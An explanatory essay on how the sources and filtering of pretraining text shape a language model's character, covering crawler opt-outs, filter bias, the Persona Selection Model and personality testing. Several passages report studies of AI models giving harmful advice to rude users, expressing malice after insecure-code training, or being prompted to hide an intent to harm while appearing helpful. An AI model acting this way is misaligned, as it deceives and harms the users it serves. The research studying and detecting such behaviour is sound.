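A site can use robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages, to ask crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite 2025 studies that found that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. In the European Union the file can also have legal force. EU law lets people mine lawfully accessible text unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable way, and developers of general-purpose models must respect the opt-out.

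Restrictions on crawling websites rose quickly after ChatGPT became popular. *terms.txt* (2026) describes an audit of major training corpora by Longpre and colleagues, which found that the share of tokens restricted by robots.txt rose from almost none in April 2023 to more than 5% in April 2024. Among the most actively maintained sites, it rose to over a quarter. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl. A site's robots.txt and terms of service often contradicted each other, so how much text a developer loses depends on which one it follows.

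Popular and reputable sites are the most likely to block the crawlers that collect training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. Among news outlets, 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. If developers honoured every block and did nothing to compensate, their news text would become less reliable on average.

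There are signs of a small shift of this kind. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl, from 2020 and 2025 and found that the share of tokens from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. They do not claim that blocking caused the change, and the share of text that a classifier rated as educational rose slightly over a similar period. Older snapshots also reduce the loss. FineWeb-Edu is an educational subset of FineWeb, and more than a fifth of its tokens from crawls before 2024 came from sites that now block Common Crawl. Developers who use those snapshots still have the old pages and mainly miss what the sites have published since.

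The newest figures cover ordinary websites, which opt out of AI training much less often. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found opt-out rates from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. The Czech rate is high mostly because Shoptet, which provides software for online shops, had begun opting its customers' sites out by default with a line in its template. That line accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, and without it the rate would have been 0.84%.

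Few owners change such settings. Where a company turns the refusal on by default, 60% to 95% of its sites have it, but where owners have to turn it on themselves, at most 2.1% do. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet introduced the line in a single release in August or September 2026. A crawl from July could therefore include thousands of shops that an October crawl would have to leave out.

When a developer obeys robots.txt, other companies decide which of their pages it can collect. Losing product pages probably matters little to an assistant's character, but the blogging site Medium announced in 2023 that it would block AI crawlers, and its pages include personal essays.

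Refusals are also hard to count. Common Crawl drops most sites that block its crawler, so researchers who take their list of sites from its archive miss many of the refusals. Lawenda compared such a list with a random sample from the Slovak domain registry and found that the list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

Honouring sites' refusals seems to reduce a model's general ability very little. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without the text that sites had withheld by January 2025, and found almost no difference in general knowledge. Knowledge of specialized subjects may suffer more. These experiments measured knowledge, so they don't show whether the models differed in manner.

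### Quality filters as a second gate

After obtaining text, developers use quality filters, such as Olmo 3's, to choose what to train on. The examples of good text used to build these filters affect whose writing is kept.

In 2022 Gururangan and colleagues showed that filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText tended to favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Because OpenWebText was selected using Reddit votes, votes cast before 2018 still helped determine which prose these filters rated as good. In 2024 Lucy and colleagues studied filtering using people's descriptions of themselves on their websites, and found that filters often exclude particular communities and topics. Both studies describe past practice, since developers have replaced many of the filters involved.

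*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem persists. It tested 16 automated filters on African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. Thirteen were more likely to remove it than to remove the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so a Wikipedia standard does not always produce this skew.

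Their estimates of how much African American Language a corpus contains are rougher, because they come from an automatic detector, and human annotators confirmed the features in fewer than half of the texts they checked. The estimates range from 0.0009% of documents in FineWeb-Edu to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection.

Deas and colleagues suspect that the text available online matters more than how it is filtered. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than song lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are scarce online, and a fairer filter could not supply more of them. Among C4 texts that annotators recognized as having features of African American Language, they judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some of these were posts in which companies imitated the style, so a model trained on C4 could learn from the imitations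 how people talk.

Different filters also select different pages. Ostendorff found that scores from the filter behind DCLM, a popular research dataset, had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the selections of IBM's GneissWeb filter, while two of Nvidia's filters correlated with them fairly well (0.53 to 0.54). A developer who adopts a colleague's filter out of habit can therefore change which pages remain. But a filter's training examples may affect a model's manner less than their content suggests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that these filters help mainly by removing bad text and that the text they keep does not closely resemble the examples, so a filter trained on patient explanations won't necessarily leave a corpus full of them.

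### Which choices could easily have gone otherwise

The table sorts the routes from most to least contingent. The order is a judgement, since the records rarely show what else a developer considered.

| Route | Who shaped the sampling frame | Main reason for using it | How contingent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum links (WebText) | Reddit users | Cheaper than selecting by hand | Very: another site or threshold would have done |
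| Pirate libraries | Volunteer uploaders | Free and quick | Very: Anthropic could have bought books |
| Licences | Publishers willing to sell | Legal access at an acceptable price | Very: talks can lapse after two emails |
| Printed books in bulk | The book trade and past readers | Legal, cheap and well written | Partly: Anthropic wanted books for their prose, but stock limited the titles |
| Free archives | Copyright law and authors | Low legal risk | Partly: the policy is optional, but it leaves few sources |
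| Web crawls | Common Crawl and site owners | Huge and free | Slightly for using the archive, very for how it ranks sites |
| Own platform | The platform's users | The company already has the text | Slightly: few companies would ignore it |

Competition might make most of this irrelevant, because every serious developer would have to get any source that improves a model, and they would all end up with much the same text. There is good evidence for this. Most developers use Common Crawl, and Anthropic was not the only one to get books from LibGen. Tech Brew reports that Meta's staff got approval to use LibGen for Llama 3, and that OpenAI has acknowledged using it but says it deleted the files before launching ChatGPT. If Mann had never downloaded LibGen, competitive pressure might well have led Anthropic to get similar books another way. This would be a case of preemption, and the download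 would explain little about how Claude turned out.

Competition rewards performance, but models trained on different collections of text can perform about equally well. Nguyen and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on their low-risk corpus and on several standard ones. Across ten benchmarks, the model trained on their corpus scored higher on average than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu and close to the one trained on DCLM. Their corpus includes some material derived from Common Crawl, so it is not fully independent of the usual sources, but its mixture of patents, filings and synthetic dialogue is very different from an ordinary web scrape. A developer choosing by benchmark score could have picked either kind of corpus, and none of the ten benchmarks measures personality.

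The District Court found that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, by spending more on staff writers, editing and computing. Books were cheaper, which made them attractive under competition. Competition also gives developers a reason to sign exclusive deals and to keep their platforms' text to themselves, which makes their corpora less alike.

The objection is therefore stronger for broad kinds of text, such as web pages and books, than for the particular pages and titles within them. It may also be stronger for the largest models than these experiments suggest, because a source that makes no difference at 1.7 billion parameters could matter at a much larger scale. Developers of the largest models rarely publish comparisons that would show whether it does.

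## How the text of a source becomes a tendency of the model

Once a text has passed the filters, it affects the model only through the weighted sum of losses that pretraining minimizes, w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ. If source i holds nᵢ tokens and the developer runs through it rᵢ times, its share of the training tokens is

wᵢ = rᵢnᵢ ÷ (r₁n₁ + r₂n₂ + … + rₙnₙ)

Suppose Larch had licensed the forum archive. One pass through its 100 billion tokens would have made up 1.7% of a six-trillion-token run. If Larch had included the archive three times and cut other text to make room, the share would have risen to 5%.

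Developers can also change a source's weight in training without adding or removing any text. Minder and colleagues pretrained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and wanted one version to learn nothing from harmful documents. They left those documents in the training data but ignored the loss on every token in them, which gave the documents a weight of zero. A list of the training data is therefore not enough to determine how much weight each source had.

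### Why a small source can matter a lot

A source's share is an average over the whole run, but the model makes each prediction in a particular context. Take the moment when someone has described a personal problem and asked what to do. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose this context turns up 20 times per million tokens in Larch's forum and once per million tokens elsewhere, and that the forum has a 5% share. In every 100 million training tokens, the 5 million from the forum contain 100 such requests and the other 95 million contain 95. The forum's share of the evidence for how to continue is

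(0.05 × 20) ÷ (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1) = 1.0 ÷ 1.95 ≈ 51%

If nothing else in the context distinguishes the forum from other text, the prediction with the lowest loss is the average of how the sources continue, weighted by these proportions. For example, if forum users answer bluntly 60% of the time and other writers 10%, the best estimate of the probability of a blunt answer is about 36%, compared with 10% if Larch had never obtained the forum.

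The same forum supplies about 1% of the evidence in a context that is only a fifth as common there as elsewhere, such as the middle of a legal contract. A source's overall share therefore predicts its influence poorly. A small source can dominate the contexts it specializes in, as state media may do in political text.

Minder and colleagues found that a small source can have a large effect. They had another model write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging each document's content against a written set of values. The comments made up only 0.55% of the training tokens. After the same post-training, models that had seen the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas, while models trained without the comments ranked learning and creativity highest. Each comment followed a special marker that later introduced the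 assistant's replies, so the comments supplied nearly all the evidence about what follows that marker.

The experiment also showed that the order of the training data matters, which the weighted sum ignores. Another version was trained on the same tokens but with the comments introduced only in midtraining, and its ranking of values did not shift. The benefits of the early comments also depended on post-training, and shrank when the researchers used ordinary answers instead of answers written in the same voice as the comments.

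### Why prediction rewards working out who is speaking

In the forum calculation, the model could not tell forum users from other writers. Usually the preceding text contains clues that the model can use to lower its loss. Suppose half of the people who give advice are blunt and answer sharply nine times in ten, and the other half are gentle and answer sharply one time in ten. A model that cannot tell them apart has to give a sharp answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of about 0.69. A model that can identify each type from earlier posts can use 0.9 or 0.1 instead, for an average loss of about 0.33.

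A speaker's traits stay fairly constant, so anything the model infers about those traits from one sentence helps it predict the next. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a story they gave to the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job and doesn't know that he has been pursuing it himself. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To predict that, it had to keep track of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know.

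Training on a quarrelsome forum may teach a model how quarrelsome people write and when such writing is likely, without making the model itself quarrelsome. Whether the assistant argues with its users depends on what kind of speaker the model predicts the assistant to be.

### The Persona Selection Model

Marks and colleagues call their view of the assistant as a simulated character the Persona Selection Model. Every character that a network learned to simulate in pretraining, whether a real person, a fictional one or an AI system, is a possible answer to the question of what the assistant is like. Post-training then provides evidence, because every example answer favors the characters who would have given it. This has the form of Bayes' rule for updating probabilities:

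P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Here P(character) is how probable the character was after pretraining, P(examples | character) is how likely that character is to give the example answers, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The result is still a probability distribution over possible assistants, which the text of a conversation can narrow further.

The account explains some puzzling experimental results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, it also began to express a wish to harm people. On this account, the examples made malicious characters more probable, because someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour did not appear, since writing such code on request is not a sign of malice. Another model,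 trained to use archaic bird names, answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states.

If the account is right, pretraining text should matter most for traits that the post-training examples don't test. Suppose two characters debug code equally well, but one is brisk with grieving people and the other is gentle. Even a million debugging examples would not change the relative odds of the two characters. Those odds would still come from pretraining, where a forum full of personal advice could have influenced them.

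If an assistant's possible characters come from pretraining, the base model should be able to recognize them. Amram (2026) tested this in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. Amram instructed an Olmo 3 assistant to secretly want to harm the user but act helpfully, collected its answers to everyday dilemmas, and removed any that looked harmful or odd. Amram then used the base model to calculate how probable each answer was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description. With 30 answers at a time, the difference ranked the secretly harmful assistant above an ordinary one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Amram asked models directly which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 was right 48% of the time and the Olmo assistant 36%. A base model from a different developer did nearly as well as Olmo's,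 so the signal is not specific to one model's weights.

Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotions were as easy to read from the internal activity of base models as from that of assistants. These results show that a base model already contains material that post-training could use to build a character, but they don't show how much of a finished assistant comes from that material.

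### Where the account may fail

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an assistant acquiring traits in a way that the Persona Selection Model does not easily explain. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories about people helping each other. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

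In another experiment, whenever someone told them not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one habit was easier to learn. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about half of its conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth.

These stories were about other people, so they gave no direct evidence about the assistant. No familiar type of person answers "don't" with a fact about bees, either. The researchers suggest that the model instead carries a pattern over from one situation to others that it represents in a similar way. The forum calculation would then also have to include resemblance, because a source would count for more when the people in it resemble a polite, knowledgeable adviser. Novels about patient teachers could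 affect an assistant more than the same amount of fiction about gangsters. But the effect on a base model was much weaker when the stories were mixed with text resembling pretraining data, so ordinary fiction in a huge corpus may have far less effect than these stories did in concentrated form.

Marks and colleagues themselves caution that much of their evidence comes from studies of the internal features that models use to represent concepts. Features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find mostly old features even if post-training had created many others. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not purely a predictor of text, because the assistant's preferences affect even the words it predicts for a user. They gave the model an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between an innocent probability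 question and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with the outcome that led to the innocent question 88% of the time and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

Reinforcement learning could weaken the account further. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an online essay, points out that reasoning models learn to generate several answers, compare them and pick the best, and that this process has little to do with any character in the corpus. Character might still affect which answers the model generates and which one it picks, but long training on hard tasks could push the model beyond anything the people in its training text did. Marks and colleagues accept that this could happen. In February 2026, they wrote that their account had not seemed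 to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though this was an impression and not a measurement.

The account is also hard to refute. When an assistant makes a mistake that no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute it to the model simulating its character badly. That is plausible, but few observations could count against a theory that allows this explanation. They list defining a persona precisely and specifying what the account rules out as future work.

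### Learning from statements

Text can also change how a model behaves without containing an example of the behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including the statement that one called Pangolin answers in German. The descriptions included no conversations with the chatbots. When the researchers asked the model a question in English and told it to reply as Pangolin, it replied in German. In this kind of learning, called out-of-context learning, the model acts on a statement that appeared in its training data but not in the prompt. The model sometimes replied in German even when the prompt mentioned only the company that made Pangolin, which required combining two facts.

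Varied wording was essential. When the training set repeated the same descriptions, the model almost never behaved as described. It did significantly better than an untrained model when paraphrases replaced a tenth of the repeats and the set stayed the same size. In the weighted sum, a repeated sentence counts as much as a new one of the same length, so a model can learn very different amounts from two sources with equal weight. This suggests that Larch could not make up for a shortage of one kind of text just by repeating what it had.

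Berglund and colleagues also found that when two sources disagreed about the chatbots, models learned to favour the more reliable one, although they tested this only by asking models to recall the descriptions. If the same holds for behaviour, a source's effect depends partly on what else is in the corpus.

GPT-3 is an old model, but larger models did better in these tests and later ones can do more. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations For Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models have inferred a fact by combining training examples that each gave only part of it. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, and it could then name at least one of them from sample replies. Training on the descriptions also led the model to display more of a chatbot's behaviour when the researchers later trained it to behave like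 that chatbot.

Statements in pretraining text could therefore have no effect on a model's behavior until post-training leads the model to apply them to itself. This is one reason to expect text about AI systems, which Tice and colleagues varied in their experiments, to affect an assistant even if the text includes no replies from an assistant.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

Researchers can also look inside a model during training. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as rudeness. Shifting the activations in the rudeness direction makes the model's writing ruder.

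Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four such vectors in 17 saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, from different points in its pretraining. The traits were evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave it a description of a man called Alex and the start of a situation to continue, such as Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet. One version of the description gave Alex the trait and another gave him the opposite. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or failed to show the intended character. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining texts and subtracted:

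v = (average with the trait) − (average with its opposite)

To check that the vector v represented the trait, the researchers added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model generated text, and measured how much more strongly the text showed the trait.

Usable trait vectors existed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. Evil was near its full effect almost immediately, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early copies of the model could still steer the finished assistant.

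The directions kept changing after they first appeared. The researchers compared each vector with its final version using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity started at about 0.3 and rose steadily, with the largest changes early on. The content of the traits also changed, with sadism becoming more common in the evil continuations as training went on. A single trait can also have several directions. When the researchers drew out evil through dialogues or stories instead of descriptions, the resulting vectors had similarities below 0.5 with one another, though each could steer the model.

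The main results carried over to Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different data mixture. Its earliest available checkpoint, from 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already had usable vectors, which also became more refined later. However, vectors for evil from most of the Apertus run had almost no effect on the finished assistant, and humour was easier to steer than in OLMo.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the natural place to intervene on a model's character. But the early appearance of a direction does not reveal where along it the finished model will sit. If h is the assistant's average activation when it answers ordinary questions, its default position along the direction is

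d = (h · v) ÷ |v|

where h · v is the dot product (multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add the results) and |v| is the length of v. Larch's two possible assistants, one trained on the forum and one on the books, could have nearly the same v for rudeness and different values of d. Both would have learned the difference between rude and polite people, since almost any large sample of the web contains plenty of each, but one would be ruder by default.

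The study followed models through training without changing their training text, so it cannot show which sources formed a direction, let alone which ones set the default position along it. Similar directions formed in two models with different data, which suggests that they don't depend on any particular source. Larch would need an ablation to learn whether the forum moved d.

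## Training on different kinds of text and testing for personality

Few researchers can afford to repeat a pretraining run with one data source changed. A cheaper approximation is continued pretraining, which trains a finished base model further on chosen text. If copies of the same model score differently on a personality test after training on different text, the text probably changed their personalities, provided that the test is valid and the differences are larger than chance would produce.

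### Eleven versions of one model

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, made eleven variants of Llama-3-8B, a base model from Meta. They used the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, after removing the parts known to be under copyright. Each variant trained on 68,551,839 tokens, a limit set by the smallest corpus, old books from Project Gutenberg. GPT-5 suggested which sources to combine into characters such as a "Health Advisor", and the researchers reviewed its suggestions. The names can be misleading. For example, the "Patent Strategist" trained on philosophy and court documents, with no dedicated collection of patents.

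The researchers then gave every model the Machine Personality Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire with a thousand items. It scores the Big Five, the traits that psychologists most often use to describe people: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). Scores run from 1 to 5.

| Variant | Added text | Open. | Consc. | Extra. | Agree. | Neur. |
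|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| Literary Classicist | Gutenberg books | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.75 |
| Inventive Technologist | Hacker News, GitHub | 2.93 | 3.13 | 2.91 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Patent Strategist | Philosophy, court documents | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.84 |
| Cultural Scholar | Gutenberg books, Wikipedia | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.06 |
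| Technical Communicator | Stack Exchange, GitHub | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Business Advisor | Enron emails, Stack Exchange, Hacker News | 2.84 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 2.99 |
| Health Advisor | Medical papers, Wikipedia | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.15 |
| Scientific Scholar | Science preprints, philosophy, grant abstracts | 3.14 | 3.13 | 3.06 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
| Scientific Mathematician | Science preprints, mathematics | 2.95 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 2.98 |
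| Legal Analyst | Court documents | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
| Biomedical Expert | Medical papers, grant abstracts | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.05 | 3.03 |

The largest shift from the original model was a 0.42-point drop in extraversion in the two variants trained on GitHub. But extraversion fell in all eleven variants, to an average of 3.03, so most of that drop seems to come from the extra training itself rather than the kind of text.

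The scores are also close to what a model would get by answering at random. Random answers on a five-point scale average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.41. The averages here range from 2.75 to 3.46, and the standard deviations from 1.07 to 1.58. If the thousand items divide evenly among the traits, each score averages about 200 answers, and random answering would give it a standard error of about 0.10. The highest and lowest of eleven such scores would typically be about 0.3 apart. The observed gaps for extraversion (0.25) and agreeableness (0.28) could therefore be due to chance alone. The gaps for neuroticism (0.40), openness (0.50) and conscientiousness (0.53) were larger, so those differences may be real.

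If the training text does affect personality scores, the effect doesn't follow the sources in any simple way. Variants trained partly on Wikipedia scored higher on conscientiousness in one comparison and lower in another. The Health Advisor, trained on medical papers and Wikipedia, scored 0.40 higher than the Biomedical Expert, trained on medical papers and grant abstracts. But the Cultural Scholar, trained on Gutenberg books and Wikipedia, had the lowest score of all, 0.26 below the variant trained on Gutenberg books alone. The paper gives only one set of scores per variant, so we can't tell how much the scores would differ between two variants trained on the same text with different seeds.

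### Whether commands in the text make a model extraverted

Wang and colleagues also claim a causal link between the language of the training text and the resulting traits. They measured five features in a 200,000-token sample of each variant's text and predicted a trait from each. For example, they expected text full of commands ("Fix the syntax error") to make a model assertive and therefore extraverted, and a varied vocabulary to make it open.

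The published scores are enough to check these predictions. The last column below gives the correlation between feature and trait across the eleven variants.

| Feature of the text | Trait | Predicted direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that are commands | Extraversion | Positive | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Openness | Positive | −0.13 |
| Sentence length | Conscientiousness | Positive | 0.34 |
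| Swings between positive and negative sentiment | Neuroticism | Positive | −0.32 |
| Impersonal rather than personal pronouns | Agreeableness | Negative | −0.09 |

Three of the five correlations have the wrong sign, including both links highlighted in the paper's abstract. None is distinguishable from zero, since with eleven data points a correlation must be above about 0.60 or below about -0.60 to be significant by the usual test.

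The researchers explain each exception separately. Commands make up 12% of the Scientific Mathematician's sentences, about twice the share in any other variant's text, yet its extraversion is only 2.99. The researchers say this is because mathematicians often write "we", which made the model agreeable instead. The Technical Communicator's text tilts even more strongly toward personal pronouns, yet its agreeableness is among the lowest, which they attribute to the frustration in technical forums. Either explanation could be right, but with five features and eleven variants, researchers can nearly always find some feature that fits an exception.

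Even strong correlations would not have shown that commands in the training text caused any differences between variants. The researchers chose which corpus each variant trained on, so a reliable difference would be an effect of the corpus, but they did not vary the commands separately. Mathematical text differs from novels in its commands but also in its subject, layout, authors and date, and any of these could be responsible. To test the effect of commands, a researcher could rewrite the same documents with more or fewer of them, train a model on each version with several seeds, and compare the results.

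A shift after continued pretraining also can't be converted into the shift that a developer's acquisition choice would have caused. These 69 million tokens would be about 0.001% of Larch's six-trillion-token run, but here they made up the whole final stage of training. Text that a model sees last may affect it more than the same text mixed in from the start, or it may affect it less, as happened with the first-person comments that Minder and colleagues introduced only in midtraining.

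### Junk posts and dark traits

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) found much larger changes in a better-known experiment, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They continued training four small assistants on posts from Twitter, now X, and defined junk in two ways. The first definition was based on engagement. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The second was based on content. GPT-4o-mini sorted sensational or superficial posts from thoughtful ones, and human annotators agreed with its labels 76% of the time.

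Each training set held about 1.22 million tokens. The models went through it three times, followed by instruction training on 5,000 examples. The researchers mixed junk and control posts so that junk made up 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training set. They measured personality with TRAIT, a test in which the model chooses what to do in concrete situations. Besides the Big Five, it covers narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Scores run from 0 to 100.

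Psychopathy produced the most striking result. The table shows it for the engagement-based posts.

| Model | No added posts | Control posts only | Junk posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

Junk posts gave a higher score than control posts in every model, but the difference was large only in Llama. The control posts, which were long and had no likes or shares, also raised Llama's score, by half as much as the junk posts did. Both kinds of post lowered the score in Qwen3 4B. Xing and colleagues found the effects of continued training on personality "non-trivial but inconsistent", so they compare models trained on junk posts with models trained on control posts, not with the original models.

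The effects on Llama's other traits were mixed. Compared with training on control posts, training on junk posts raised narcissism from 21.9 to 47 and lowered agreeableness from 75.3 to 64.3, but it also raised extraversion from 44.3 to 54.1.

The evidence that junk posts damage a model's reasoning is considerably better than the evidence that they change its character. Llama's psychopathy score did not rise steadily with the share of junk, going from 39.7 with no junk to 39.3, 29.4, 74.1 and 75.7. When junk was defined by content instead, the score was lower at 80% junk (9.3) than with no junk (25.8). Accuracy on a set of science questions, however, fell at every step as the share of engagement-based junk rose, from 72.1% to 57.2%.

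Differences between the posts may explain the personality changes. The engagement-based junk was angrier and more negative than the control posts, and contained "I" and "me" more often. But the content-based junk was also more toxic than its controls, and models trained on it tended to become less narcissistic. Xing and colleagues call these features potential mediators without claiming that they caused the changes, which is more careful than how *Experiences Build Characters* treats commands and vocabulary.

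Another possibility is that the training partly undid the models' post-training. All four were finished assistants before the experiment, and further training on even harmless text can weaken an assistant's refusal of dangerous requests. Llama's score for complying with such requests rose from 61.4 to 68 after training on control posts and to 88.8 after training on junk. Some of the new "psychopathy" may therefore reflect weakened post-training rather than a trait the model learned from Twitter. This matters for acquisition choices because developers normally add social media text before post-training.

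Further training repaired only part of the damage. Instruction training on 50,000 examples, which had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, helped more than further training on clean web text. It still left Llama 17.3 percentage points below its original accuracy on the science questions, and a similar gap remained in its refusals. The paper reports these gaps only for reasoning, retrieval and safety, so it is unclear whether the personality scores recovered. Its extra comparisons with ordinary web text and randomly chosen tweets also leave out personality. A gentler training setting prevented most of the damage to reasoning, so the size of the effect depends on how aggressive the training is as well as on the posts.

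No independent replication seems to have appeared. Xing and colleagues repeated the reasoning tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama and found smaller losses, but they didn't report its personality scores. They also say the study doesn't simulate pretraining from scratch, where other text would dilute the junk. They estimate that about 17% of the Pile is social or user-generated text, far below the 80% at which Llama's psychopathy score jumped.

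The more informative experiment would pretrain models from scratch on mixtures that differ in one source, then give them all the same post-training. Tice and colleagues come closest to this design and also measured personality, but they varied text about AI rather than broad kinds of writing.

### What a questionnaire score measures

Psychologists wrote the Big Five questionnaires for people, who can think about their friends, moods and past when they answer, whereas a language model has only the text of the question and whatever its training makes likely to follow. The multiple-choice format is another problem for base models, such as the variants that took the Machine Personality Inventory, because their answers may reflect how multiple-choice tests usually look in their training text.

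Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a study of 18 models, led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind. Large instruction-trained models answered reliably, and their scores were related to how they behaved in other tasks. Smaller models and base models answered inconsistently, according to St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*. This inconsistency may explain why the eleven earlier sets of scores look so close to random.

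Researchers disagree about how consistently finished assistants answer personality tests. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) provides the main evidence for stability. It tested each model under 2,500 settings and found consistent answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reviews other studies which found that answers change with the format of the prompt and the order of the options. Those studies also found that models tend to agree with whatever statement they are given and to choose the answer that sounds best.

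Stable answers would not be enough, because every assistant might give the same flattering ones. *Chatbots with personality?*, from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, compares seven models with 70 people. The models described themselves consistently, and as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people described themselves.

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero et al., 2026) tested the approach on 244 models from 49 families. The original questions, written for people, did not adequately describe language models, though some adapted versions did. Even with the best adapted questionnaire, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, so they were effectively a single trait, whereas in people the five are largely separate. Because the questionnaire barely separates the models,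 it is poorly suited to detecting the effect of training one of them on 69 million tokens.

### Observing behaviour instead

One reply is that the method is sound but the tests measure the wrong traits, and that models would describe themselves accurately if asked about things models do. Contreras tested this by writing 300 items about habits such as refusing too readily and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five consistent factors, including guardedness and verbosity. The result was very reliable by the usual standards of questionnaire design.

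Contreras then gave the models 20 everyday requests, five times each, and had people rate a sample of the 2,500 responses on the same five factors. Three language models acting as judges rated all 2,500. The human ratings and the judges' ratings of each model correlated at 0.51 on average, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. But the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as much more guarded. Verbosity was the only partial exception, at 0.40, and that correlation was uncertain because there were so few models.

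Narrower questions predict behaviour somewhat better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models four tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking and a test of whether the model gives in to social pressure. Before each task, they asked the model either Big Five questions or what it intended to do in that task. The Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. For the card game, the social pressure test and a test of honesty, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, about as well as people's intentions predict their behaviour.

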